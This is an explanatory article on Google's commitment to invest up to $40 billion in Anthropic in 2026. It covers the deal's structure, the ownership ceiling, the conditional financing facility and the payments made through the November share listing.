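# Google's commitment to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic

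## What are the two companies, and why did Anthropic need so much money?

On 24 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. The deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion. Google was already both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) noted that Amazon, which is in a similar position, had promised up to $25 billion days before.

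### The two companies

Seven people founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Hobart (2026) recounts in *Understanding Anthropic* that four of them had earlier helped write the paper on "scaling laws", the finding that language models improve predictably as developers give them more computing power and data. Hobart sees the company as one large bet on that finding. If the bet is right, more computing power will keep producing better models, and a company that believes this will keep wanting more computing power than it has.

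About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay according to how much they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Much of the use is programming. Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, grew rapidly in popularity at the end of 2025. Hobart notes that its heavy enterprise users (those at the 95th percentile) spend about 20 times as much a month as enterprise customers who don't use it.

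Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing its shares, describes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

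Google is far larger and richer than Anthropic. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned $62.6 billion on revenue of $109.9 billion in the first three months of 2026, Liedtke (2026) reported for the Associated Press. That profit was more than six times the immediate $10 billion investment. Much of Google's revenue comes from search advertising, but it also rents out computing through Google Cloud, whose revenue grew 63% in the same quarter and passed $20 billion for the first time, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Google develops its own AI models, called Gemini, which compete with Claude, but Google Cloud also sells access to Claude, as do the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through these three cloud businesses.

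Even Google does not pay for its AI plans out of profits alone. In April 2026 Alphabet raised its capital spending forecast for the year to between $180 billion and $190 billion, and later planned to sell $80 billion of new stock, as the Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B* reported.

Google also designs chips. Its tensor processing unit, or TPU, does the arithmetic needed to train AI models and to run them for customers. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns the standard way takes a billion multiplications, and a large model multiplies grids constantly. A TPU has thousands of small multipliers side by side that pass results directly to their neighbors, which avoids slow reads and writes to memory. Nvidia's graphics processing unit, or GPU, is the better-known alternative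 and handles a wider range of tasks. Google long kept TPUs in its own data centers and rented out time on them. By the third quarter of 2026 it was also selling whole TPU systems, and AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026) lists those sales among the causes of Google Cloud's growth.

Anthropic does not depend on Google alone for hardware. It uses Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and assigns each job to whichever chip suits it. In April 2026 it still called Amazon its primary cloud provider.

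### Why the spending comes first

An AI company uses computing to serve customers, which brings in money right away, and to do research and train future models, which may pay off a year later or never. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

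The gap was wider in 2025, when Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. After salaries and other expenses, its operating loss was $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. These figures come from a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarized. Anthropic finished 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments.

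That would have paid for a couple more years of losses at the 2025 rate. The harder problem was timing. A data center needs land, a building, a grid connection, cooling and chips, and somebody has to order most of these long before the first customer can use it. The industry measures data center capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, one gigawatt keeps about 670,000 chips running. Power is a convenient unit because electricity is often the scarcest input and because it allows comparison between sites that use different chips. It is still a rough unit, because new chips do more work per watt than old ones.

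On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed up for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom, with the first of it due in 2027. The company therefore had to estimate in spring 2026 how much demand there would be for Claude in 2027 and beyond. If it guesses too high, it owes money for machines that nobody needs. Kahn points out that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether it uses the capacity or not. The company stated the consequence in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

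Anthropic's compute commitments had reached about $895 billion by November 2026, according to *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO* (Yu, 2026).

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised from investors by October 2026, with $131 billion still on hand. Anthropic's operations had also begun to generate cash, $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. These figures suggest that the capital mainly backs bills that have not yet come due. Such backing matters because a supplier about to build several gigawatts of capacity for one young company has good reason to ask whether that company will be able to pay.

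In April Anthropic had much less money to spare. It had the $20 billion from the end of 2025 and another $30 billion from a funding round in February. But it had pledged the previous November to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and it had also taken on the new TPU contract, which its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called the company's largest computing commitment to date. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) described Google's investment as an expansion of that agreement.

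### Demand in the spring of 2026

Anthropic usually describes its growth in run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year. A company that takes in $2.5 billion in a month has a run-rate of $30 billion, even if it took in far less the month before. The investment firm InterCapital puts Anthropic's run-rate at about $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. By the end of 2025 it was about $9 billion. In the announcement of 6 April 2026, Anthropic said its run-rate had passed $30 billion.

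Run-rate figures make a growing company's revenue look higher, and the $30 billion claimed in April reflected only Anthropic's latest and best weeks. Revenue for the whole first quarter of 2026 was $4.731 billion, or about $19 billion a year, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra that takes the quarterly figure from the prospectus. But second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion, or about $46 billion a year, so the April claim held up and revenue soon exceeded it.

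The number of large customers grew at a similar pace. In February Anthropic counted more than 500 businesses that each spent over $1 million a year, and less than two months later it counted more than 1,000.

Anthropic's computing capacity did not keep up with demand. When it announced its deal with Amazon on 20 April, the company acknowledged that growth had put "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure and that consumer use in particular had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. The Amazon deal was expected to add meaningful capacity within three months and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year.

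A shortage of computing capacity directly reduces sales. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed Anthropic's options when capacity runs out: limit how much customers use, make new customers wait, or buy scarcer computing elsewhere, possibly at a higher price. Money helps with the last option, though slowly. In November 2026, seven months after Google's promise, Nick Patience cited a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

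### Shares, notes and promises

A few financial terms are needed to follow what Google bought.

A *pre-money* valuation is what a company is taken to be worth before new investment, and a *post-money* valuation adds the new cash. In Anthropic's February round, investors agreed that the company was worth $350 billion and put in $30 billion, which gave them 7.9% of a company worth $380 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google's deal used the same $350 billion valuation, which excludes the money raised in February. By itself, a $10 billion investment buys 2.8% of a company at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, but only 1.2% at $800 billion. Other investors had by then offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

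*Dilution* is the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to somebody else. Someone who held 10% of Anthropic before the February round and bought nothing in it held about 9.2% afterwards. The stake was still worth about $35 billion, because the company's value rose from $350 billion to $380 billion. Sales of existing shares do not dilute anyone. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 at $83 a share, it sold about 956 million new shares, and existing holders sold about 24 million of theirs (Anthropic, 2026). The company received nothing for the holders' shares.

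A *convertible note* is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Suppose an investor lends $100 million and may take repayment in shares at $10 each, or 10 million shares. If the shares rise to $40, the investor's claim is worth $400 million. A company that reports such notes at their current value must then record a $300 million loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of that to the rising value of its convertible notes. Its operating loss was $693 million.

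*Nonvoting shares* give their holder a stake in a company but no say in electing its directors. If 15 of a company's 100 shares are nonvoting, whoever holds those 15 receives 15% of any dividend, and someone else can hold a majority of the votes with 43 of the other 85. Anthropic's nonvoting shares are called Class N stock, and it issues them mainly to what it calls strategic business partners. Class N has the same claim on profits as the ordinary Class A stock but no vote, except where the law requires one. It generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets a vote.

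A *commitment* is a promise of money that may be paid later or not at all. If an investor promises a company $40 million, with $10 million today and $30 million once sales reach a target, the company can spend $10 million today but may never receive the rest if sales fall short. Anthropic's $895 billion in computing commitments to suppliers is also not all due at once; Patience put the amount due over the following 12 months at $70 billion. Google has likewise paid in stages. In November 2026 it paid Anthropic about $10 billion for new shares, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that this reduced the sum Anthropic could still request from Google, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

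## How did Google's stake grow between 2023 and early 2026?

By March 2025 Google had paid Anthropic more than $3 billion and owned about 14% of the company, through a series of purchases that neither company itemized in public. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Alphabet's securities filings for 2026 still referred to Anthropic only as "a private company". The history before April 2026 therefore rests mostly on press leaks and on documents that Anthropic gave a court in 2025, and the reported amounts don't quite add up.

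### The purchases

Google's first investment became public in February 2023, a month before Anthropic launched Claude. The usual figure is $300 million, as in The Verge's article *Google invested $300 million in AI firm founded by former OpenAI researchers*. A Bloomberg report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) put it at almost $400 million, citing a person familiar with the deal. Both companies declined to comment on the investment but announced that Anthropic would use Google's cloud. The Financial Times reported that Google was getting about 10% of Anthropic, which would value the company at about $3 billion if Google paid $300 million.

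In May 2023 Anthropic raised $450 million in its Series C funding round. The venture capital firm Spark Capital led the round, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Anthropic named Google among the other participants but did not say how much Google contributed.

In October 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had agreed to a much larger investment of up to $2 billion, with $500 million paid upfront and up to $1.5 billion more over time. The April 2026 commitment is twenty times as large but has the same structure, with a smaller sum immediately and a larger one later.

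In January 2025, news outlets reported that Google was investing another $1 billion in Anthropic. THE Journal's *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2025) noted that Anthropic was also in late-stage talks to raise $2 billion from other investors at a $60 billion valuation. That round closed in March, raising $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation.

The last known item before 2026 is a $750 million convertible note. The companies agreed on it in 2023, and Google was due to pay in September 2025.

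| Date | Amount | Form | Valuation of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About $300 million (Bloomberg: almost $400 million) | Stake of about 10% | About $3 billion, implied by the price |
| May 2023 | Unknown part of a $450 million round | Shares | About $4.1 billion, as reported |
| October 2023 | Up to $2 billion: $500 million upfront, the rest over time | Unclear | Unclear |
| January 2025 | $1 billion, as reported | Unclear | $60 billion under discussion in a separate round |
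| September 2025 (due date) | $750 million, agreed in 2023 | Convertible note | $183 billion in that month's funding round |

The lower figure of $300 million for early 2023, the $2 billion Google promised in October 2023 and a further $1 billion add up to $3.3 billion. That fits the "more than $3 billion" The New York Times reported in March 2025, provided Google had paid nearly all of the promised $2 billion by then.

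It is unclear whether the $750 million note was part of the $2 billion. The companies agreed on the note in 2023, so it could have been the last installment. In that case, Google had paid only about $2.6 billion by March 2025, plus whatever it put into the May 2023 round, and the Times' total looks too high. It seems more likely that the note was in addition to the $2 billion. Google's spending before April 2026 would then be slightly over $4 billion, if it paid for the note as planned. Gruber (2026) also assumes $4 billion.

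In July 2026, Bloomberg still put Google's earlier investments at $3 billion, according to 董 in *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*. This may be a newer count that includes the note, or it may repeat the March 2025 figure. On either total, Google had spent less than half of the $10 billion it promised in April 2026 to pay immediately.

### What the court documents showed

The 14% figure became public because the US Justice Department, after winning a monopoly case against Google over internet search, proposed a remedy that could have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. In February 2025 Anthropic asked the court for permission to take part in the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025), Anthropic's motion described Google as a minority investor with nonvoting shares and no board representation.

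The New York Times then obtained legal filings that Anthropic had submitted in the case, and published the numbers on 11 March 2025. Climateer Investing's *Inside Google’s Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic* (2025) reproduces much of the article. According to the filings, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights. The $750 million note and its due date also come from the filings.

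Voting rights would have let Google help choose directors and approve or block a merger. A board seat would have given it a say in decisions such as hiring the chief executive or signing a very large supply contract. A board observer has no vote but attends meetings and usually receives the same papers as the directors. That access alone could be valuable to a competitor, since the papers may cover prices, spending and plans for new models.

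Anthropic gave some investors board representation. Spark Capital gained it through its partner Yasmin Razavi after leading the $450 million round in May 2023. Google had neither a board seat nor an observer, although it had invested several times the total amount raised in that round.

It is unclear whether the 14% was Google's stake before or after the $3.5 billion round that closed that month. New investors in that round got about 5.7% of the company. If Google held 14% before the round and bought nothing in it, it held about 13.2% afterwards.

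Judge Amit Mehta denied Anthropic's request to intervene in the Google search remedy case in April 2025. MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025) reported that one of his reasons was that neither company had indicated that Google wanted to invest in Anthropic again. A $750 million note was due five months later, but the companies had agreed on it long before, so it was arguably not a new investment. About a year after the ruling, Google promised to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

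### Why the percentage rose so little

Between early 2023 and March 2025, Google's total investment in Anthropic grew roughly tenfold, while its share of the company rose from about 10% to 14%.

Google's later investments bought smaller shares of Anthropic mostly because the company's valuation had risen. In early 2023, Anthropic was worth $3 billion, so $1 billion equaled a third of its value. Google reportedly invested another $1 billion in January 2025, when other investors were discussing a valuation of $60 billion. At that price, Google's investment would have bought about 1.6% of the company.

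Dilution accounts for much of the rest. In the May 2023 round, investors paid $450 million for 11% of Anthropic at a $4.1 billion valuation, so a shareholder who owned 10% beforehand and bought nothing was left with 8.9%. Google took part in that round, so its stake fell by less or not at all. But Anthropic kept issuing shares to others, and each time Google had to buy more to keep the same percentage.

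Keeping a 14% stake became very expensive as Anthropic's funding rounds grew. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, and $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion. To keep 14% through both rounds, Google would have had to supply 14% of the new money, or about $6 billion, well above its total investment since 2023.

Convertible notes also make the comparison less clear, because a note doesn't add to its holder's stake until it converts into shares. If part of Google's $3 billion was still in notes in March 2025, the 14% did not yet include it. Amazon had invested $8 billion by then, much of it also through notes, which would dilute Google's stake when they converted.

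At Anthropic's March 2025 valuation, Google's 14% stake was worth $8.6 billion, more than two and a half times what Google had paid if its investment totaled $3.3 billion.

### The 15% ceiling

Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* dates the 15% ceiling to 2023 and describes the $750 million note as the payment that would take Google up to it. The note would do so if it converted at the March 2025 valuation. Google's 14% was then worth $8.61 billion, and adding $750 million gives $9.36 billion of a company worth $62.25 billion, or 15.0%. By September 2025, however, Anthropic's valuation had tripled, and $750 million would have bought only 0.4%. The increase in Google's stake therefore depends on the conversion price in the 2023 agreement.

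The ceiling was still in place when Anthropic prepared to list its shares. Cape Fear Advisors found caps of 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon in the amended prospectus of November 2026.

The companies' reasons for agreeing to a ceiling can only be inferred. Anthropic had an obvious reason to limit a competitor's ownership. Taking away Google's votes helps only while Google keeps the shares, because an unaffiliated buyer would generally get votes with them. Without a ceiling, Google could in principle build up 30% of the company and sell it to one buyer, who would then have a large block of votes. A ceiling also reassures Amazon that Google will not gradually absorb Anthropic.

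Google had an accounting reason of its own to limit its stake and go without votes or a board seat. American rules presume that an investor with 20% or more of a company's voting stock has significant influence over it, and such an investor normally has to record its share of the company's profits and losses in its own accounts. Influence can also come from a board seat or other ties, so a holder with 14%, no votes and no director is less likely to have to do this. In 2025, 14% of Anthropic's operating loss was $1.1 billion.

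Google also had a legal reason to keep its stake small and non-voting. It was already defending itself against monopoly claims when it first invested, and such a stake is easier to present as a passive investment. Anthropic relied on these features when it described Google to the court in February 2025.

The ceiling limits Google's shares but still lets it invest more money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the agreement for Google's November 2026 share purchase covered the case where the full purchase would have taken Google over the ceiling. Anthropic could then issue fewer shares and take the remaining money through a "rollover note".

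### The holding at the start of 2026

Journalists were still using the 14% figure more than a year after March 2025. In May 2026, Gruber applied it to the February valuation of $380 billion and estimated Google's stake at a little over $50 billion. A month later, Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, applied it to a valuation of $965 billion and got roughly $135 billion. The figure turned out to be close to the 13.7% that Anthropic projected for Google after the November listing, but Google had bought many more shares in the meantime.

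The funding rounds allow a rough estimate of Google's stake in early 2026. Investors in the September 2025 round got 7.1% of the company, and investors in the February 2026 round got 7.9%. If Google held 14% before these rounds and bought nothing in either, its stake fell to about 12.0%. The $750 million note would raise this to between 12.4% and 12.9%, depending on whether it converted at the September or the March 2025 valuation. Google evidently no longer held the note by 30 September 2026, because Cape Fear Advisors found that every Anthropic note outstanding on that date belonged to Amazon. New shares for employees and the notes that Amazon converted in early 2026 may have reduced Google's percentage somewhat.

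If Google owned 12% to 13% of Anthropic, as estimated, its stake was worth between $46 billion and $49 billion at the February valuation. That is a little less than Gruber's figure but still more than ten times what Google had paid.

Dilution had also left Google further below its 14.99% ceiling. In March 2025 it could add only about one percentage point to its stake. By February 2026, on the same estimate, it could buy between $9 billion and $13 billion of new shares at that month's price before reaching the ceiling.

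## What did Google promise in April 2026, and on what conditions?

On 24 April, Google promised to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if performance targets were met. The public did not learn what kind of targets these were until 26 October, when Anthropic filed its prospectus and attached its contracts with Google.

The announcement also vaguely linked the deal to a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. Bloomberg Law said Google would support the expansion in addition to investing, while The News' *Google to invest up to $40bn in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) described the expansion as the purpose of the $10 billion. Google has to provide chips and data centers under the first reading, but only money under the second. Both are probably right, because Anthropic needed cash to pay for the TPU capacity in its early April contract with Google and Broadcom.

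EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported from the prospectus that the underlying agreement dates from March 2026, although news coverage in April treated the investment as new. The companies had therefore already signed the agreement when Anthropic announced the TPU contract, and they did not disclose it for more than three weeks after signing. They probably negotiated the two deals together.

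### One share price, two valuations

Google's deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, the pre-money valuation of the February round led by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Google paid the same price per share as the investors in that round. Press reports that spring also gave a valuation of $380 billion, which was the round's post-money valuation.

If Anthropic had started February with 350 million shares worth $1,000 each, the February investors' $30 billion would have bought 30 million new shares, bringing the total to 380 million. Google's $10 billion would then have bought another 10 million shares at the same price, or 2.6% of the new total of 390 million.

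If the $350 billion valuation had covered the whole company, including February's cash, each of the 380 million shares would have cost only $921, and Google's $10 billion alone would have bought 2.8% of the company.

Google received Series G-2 preferred stock, which also suggests that it paid the February price, since the February round was Series G. Holders of preferred stock collect their money before holders of common stock if the company closes or is sold. Google's shares had no voting rights. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same series, which lowers Google's stake from 2.6% to 2.5%.

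Google's price soon looked very good. On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion ($900 billion pre-money). At that price, $10 billion would buy 1.1% of the company (10/910) if invested on its own, or 1.0% (10/965) as part of the $65 billion round. The shares Google bought at February's price were worth about $23 billion at May's price, if Anthropic issued few other shares in between.

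Anthropic could apparently have charged more even in April, when other investors were offering to invest at valuations of $800 billion or more. At $800 billion, the shares Google got would have cost about $20 billion. If those offers were serious, Anthropic gave up roughly $10 billion by selling at the February price.

The signing date explains only part of this. In March the February valuation was just weeks old, but Amazon signed its agreement in April and still got the same series of shares. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, which Google and Amazon could supply but a venture capital fund could not. Anthropic may have accepted a low share price partly in exchange for that capacity.

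### How Anthropic can ask for the rest

The contingent tranche is a financing facility. Google must provide money if Anthropic requests it and meets the conditions, but Google cannot make Anthropic take it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic can make requests until December 2030 and had made none by 30 June 2026.

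The same agreement also gave Google the right to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the offering price if Anthropic listed its shares. Whatever Google spent on that stock would reduce the facility by the same amount.

| Part of the agreement | Amount | Who decides | Conditions | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate investment | About $10 billion | Agreed at signing | None reported | Series G-2 nonvoting preferred stock at the February price |
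| Financing facility | Up to $30 billion as announced; $20 billion available in October 2026 | Anthropic, until December 2030 | Terms in certain computing contracts; revenue targets | Notes that can convert into nonvoting shares |
| Option at the listing | Up to $10 billion, subtracted from the facility | Google | A public offering | Class N stock at the offering price |

To draw on the facility, Anthropic has to satisfy conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties. This requirement is probably meant to ensure that the capacity Google's money is supposed to pay for is on its way. Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months also has to reach a target. So "performance" in the April announcement meant commercial performance, not Claude's results on tests of AI ability.

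Google then pays and receives a note. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calls the contract behind the facility a "note purchase agreement". The note can convert into nonvoting shares as long as Google's holding stays within its 14.99% ceiling. Any part that would take Google over the ceiling remains an interest-free loan.

The ceiling probably explains why the companies chose notes. Earlier funding rounds suggest that Google held between 12.4% and 12.9% of Anthropic after the February round. The first $10 billion would have raised its stake to between 14.5% and 15%, leaving almost no room under the ceiling. Another $30 billion at the same price would have taken Google above 20%. With notes, Anthropic could get the money first and issue the shares later, once sales of stock to other investors had diluted Google's stake.

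Zinner reports that Google can waive its ceiling and Amazon can waive its own. A ceiling that Google can lift seems better suited to protecting Google, which had accounting and legal reasons to keep its stake small, than to protecting Anthropic from a competitor.

#### Why the prospectus gives $20 billion

In April, $30 billion of Google's commitment was conditional, but in October Anthropic disclosed only $20 billion of further financing. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet reports a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company". *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts attached to the prospectus still tie $30 billion of Google's funding to revenue targets.

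The most likely explanation is that Google invested $10 billion in the May funding round and the companies counted this against the facility. EconoTimes reported that Amazon similarly put $5 billion into that round, which left $15 billion of a $20 billion facility. Google's $10 billion in preferred stock, $10 billion in May and $20 billion still available would also add up to $40 billion.

It is also possible that the April figure counted both the $20 billion facility and Google's $10 billion option. That would have been misleading, because every dollar Google spends through the option reduces the facility by a dollar. In that case, Google's promise was worth at most $30 billion in total. The $30 billion in the contracts makes this explanation less likely.

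### The targets that Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic published its financing contracts with large parts blacked out. Rijo reports that the missing passages include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and several conversion prices. American securities rules let a company leave out contract details that it treats as private or confidential if they are not material, which roughly means that they would not affect a reasonable investor's decision.

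Anthropic has therefore taken the position that investors don't need the numbers that determine whether it can receive up to $20 billion. This is easier to defend after the listing, from which the company expected to net about $117 billion, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. It would have been much harder to defend in April, when the conditional part of Google's investment equaled more than half of Anthropic's reserves at the start of the year and the money it raised in February combined.

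The targets are undisclosed, but Anthropic has said that its revenue historically exceeded them. Its revenue for the twelve months to June 2026 was between $16.3 billion, the total for the first half of 2026, and $20.9 billion, the total for that half plus all of 2025. Any target in force by the end of June was therefore below $20.9 billion. Targets for later years may be far higher.

Revenue over the past twelve months is a stricter measure than the run-rate figures Anthropic often announces. Its run-rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, more than twice its revenue over the previous year.

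Twelve-month revenue can also keep rising for months after a company stops growing, so the company can still pass this kind of test. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion. If it had earned exactly that much in every later quarter, its twelve-month revenue would still have risen until it reached $46.2 billion in March 2027, because each new quarter would have replaced a much smaller one from the year before.

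How much protection this gives Anthropic depends on how quickly the targets rise. If they stay near the 2026 level, the facility is close to an unconditional promise. If they started at $20 billion in mid-2026 and doubled every year, they would reach $320 billion by mid-2030, and Anthropic could grow very fast and still miss them. Without knowing the targets, outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth or sensibly estimate how likely Google is to pay the rest.

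The hidden conversion prices could matter just as much, because a price that looked reasonable when the companies agreed on it can become extremely generous. For example, Amazon's older notes cover only $6.2 billion of lending but convert at about $3.37 a share. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the shares they convert into were worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price of $83.

Google will get $10 billion of shares for $10 billion if its notes convert at the market price on the day, but it could get several times as much if they convert at a price fixed in March 2026. The $350 billion valuation doesn't show which price applies, because Anthropic attached it only to the immediate investment. For the option at the listing, Google had to pay the offering price.

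### What happens if Anthropic misses a target

If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer, rather than cancel, the money that depends on it. For example, if Anthropic asks for $5 billion in 2028 and its revenue is too low, Google can hold the money back, but Anthropic could presumably get it if revenue later catches up. Deferral becomes more like refusal as the deadline approaches. If Anthropic were still below the target in December 2030, Google would in practice never pay, unless the contract extends the period in such cases.

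The first $10 billion is safe either way. Google bought shares with it, and shareholders normally can't demand their money back because sales disappoint.

Anthropic could also get some of the contingent money without passing any test if Google chose to use its option at the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported on 10 November that Google had not yet used the option. Google then used it in full. Zinner points out that this $10 billion reached Anthropic without the conditions that would have applied to a request under the facility.

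### Why pay in stages?

The main advantage for Google was that it would lose less if Anthropic did badly. If Claude's customers had moved to a competitor in the summer of 2026, Google would have had $10 billion of new money at risk instead of $40 billion. Google could also keep the contingent $30 billion for longer, an amount equal to about a sixth of what Alphabet expected to spend on data centers and other capital projects in 2026. And because Google sells computing to Anthropic, it could use the revenue targets to check regularly whether Anthropic was earning enough to pay.

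This caution probably left Google with a smaller stake. At the February price, $30 billion would have bought about 7% of Anthropic, compared with 3.2% at May's pre-money valuation of $900 billion. But the ceiling would have stopped Google from taking the full 7% in shares anyway, unless it was waived.

The option made up for a little of this. Demand for newly listed shares often exceeds supply, so even a large investor may get fewer than it wants. The option guaranteed Google $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, $5.91 above that price, which gave Google a paper gain of about $700 million on the 120 million shares it bought.

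Anthropic benefits from the same difference in price. Raising $30 billion at $900 billion instead of $350 billion leaves its existing shareholders with about four more percentage points of the company, each worth $9 billion at the higher valuation. This assumes that Google's notes convert at close to the later price, but the blacked-out terms may set a different one.

The facility also costs Anthropic little. Money that stays in notes because of the ceiling carries no interest. By comparison, Broadcom, which has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the rent on chips, charges 9% a year, or $900 million a year on a $10 billion loan, and 13% while Anthropic is in breach. Anthropic doesn't have to use the facility if it can raise money elsewhere on better terms, as it did in May, when most of the $65 billion came from other investors.

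Google's money becomes less certain when Anthropic might need it most. So many of Anthropic's computing bills are fixed that a sharp fall in sales would leave it short of cash, and the same fall could eventually allow Google to defer payment. Because the twelve-month measure changes slowly, Anthropic would probably see the trouble coming and could ask for the money while it still met the target. Companies often draw on bank credit lines early for the same reason.

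The facility offers better protection against a bad stock market. If investors turned against AI companies in general while Claude kept selling well, Anthropic might be able to sell shares only at very low prices, or not at all. Google would still have to pay if Anthropic met the revenue targets and the conditions in its computing contracts.

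## How much of the $40 billion has been paid, and what does Google own now?

By 20 November 2026, Google had paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion, and Anthropic could still ask for the last $10 billion. After the listing, Google owned about 1.77 billion shares, or 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the size of the holding from Anthropic's final prospectus. Based on the article's figures, Google had spent about $33 billion on Anthropic since 2023.

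| When | Google paid | What Google received | Price | Left of the $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between March and June 2026 | About $10 billion | Series G-2 preferred stock | February price ($350 billion pre-money) | $30 billion |
| Between April and June 2026, probably in May | About $10 billion | Probably shares in the Series H funding round | Probably the May price ($900 billion pre-money) | $20 billion |
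| 20 November 2026 | About $10 billion | About 120 million Class N shares | $83 a share | $10 billion |

### The first $20 billion

The evidence for the first two payments comes mostly from Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter ended 30 June, gives the terms of the $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed private company. Alphabet would pay in stages through 2030, in exchange for notes or shares, if the private company reached certain operational and financial milestones. The amount, deadline and conditions match what Anthropic later disclosed about Google's financing facility.

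Three months earlier, the same commitment had stood at $30 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 董, so Google had invested another $10 billion between April and June. Google's option to buy shares at the listing was still unused when the commitment fell to $20 billion, so the companies had not reached their $40 billion figure in April by adding that option to a $20 billion facility.

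Alphabet's cash flow supports the view that Google had made both $10 billion payments to Anthropic by the end of June 2026. Alphabet spent $22.1 billion on securities that don't trade on a public market in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting the two payments leaves $2.1 billion for everything else, close to the previous year's total. If Google had made only one of the payments by the end of June, Alphabet would have put about $12 billion into other private investments.

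The date of the first payment is less certain. The companies signed their agreement in March, and the $30 billion outstanding at the end of that month excluded the first $10 billion. Google may have paid that $10 billion by then. But the first $10 billion never depended on milestones, and the $30 billion may have included only the money that did.

### At what price did Google invest the second $10 billion?

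The second payment almost certainly went into Series H, the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on 28 May. According to a statement by GIC (2026), the round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. Amazon supplied $5 billion of that $15 billion. The other $10 billion equals the drop in Google's remaining commitment in the same quarter.

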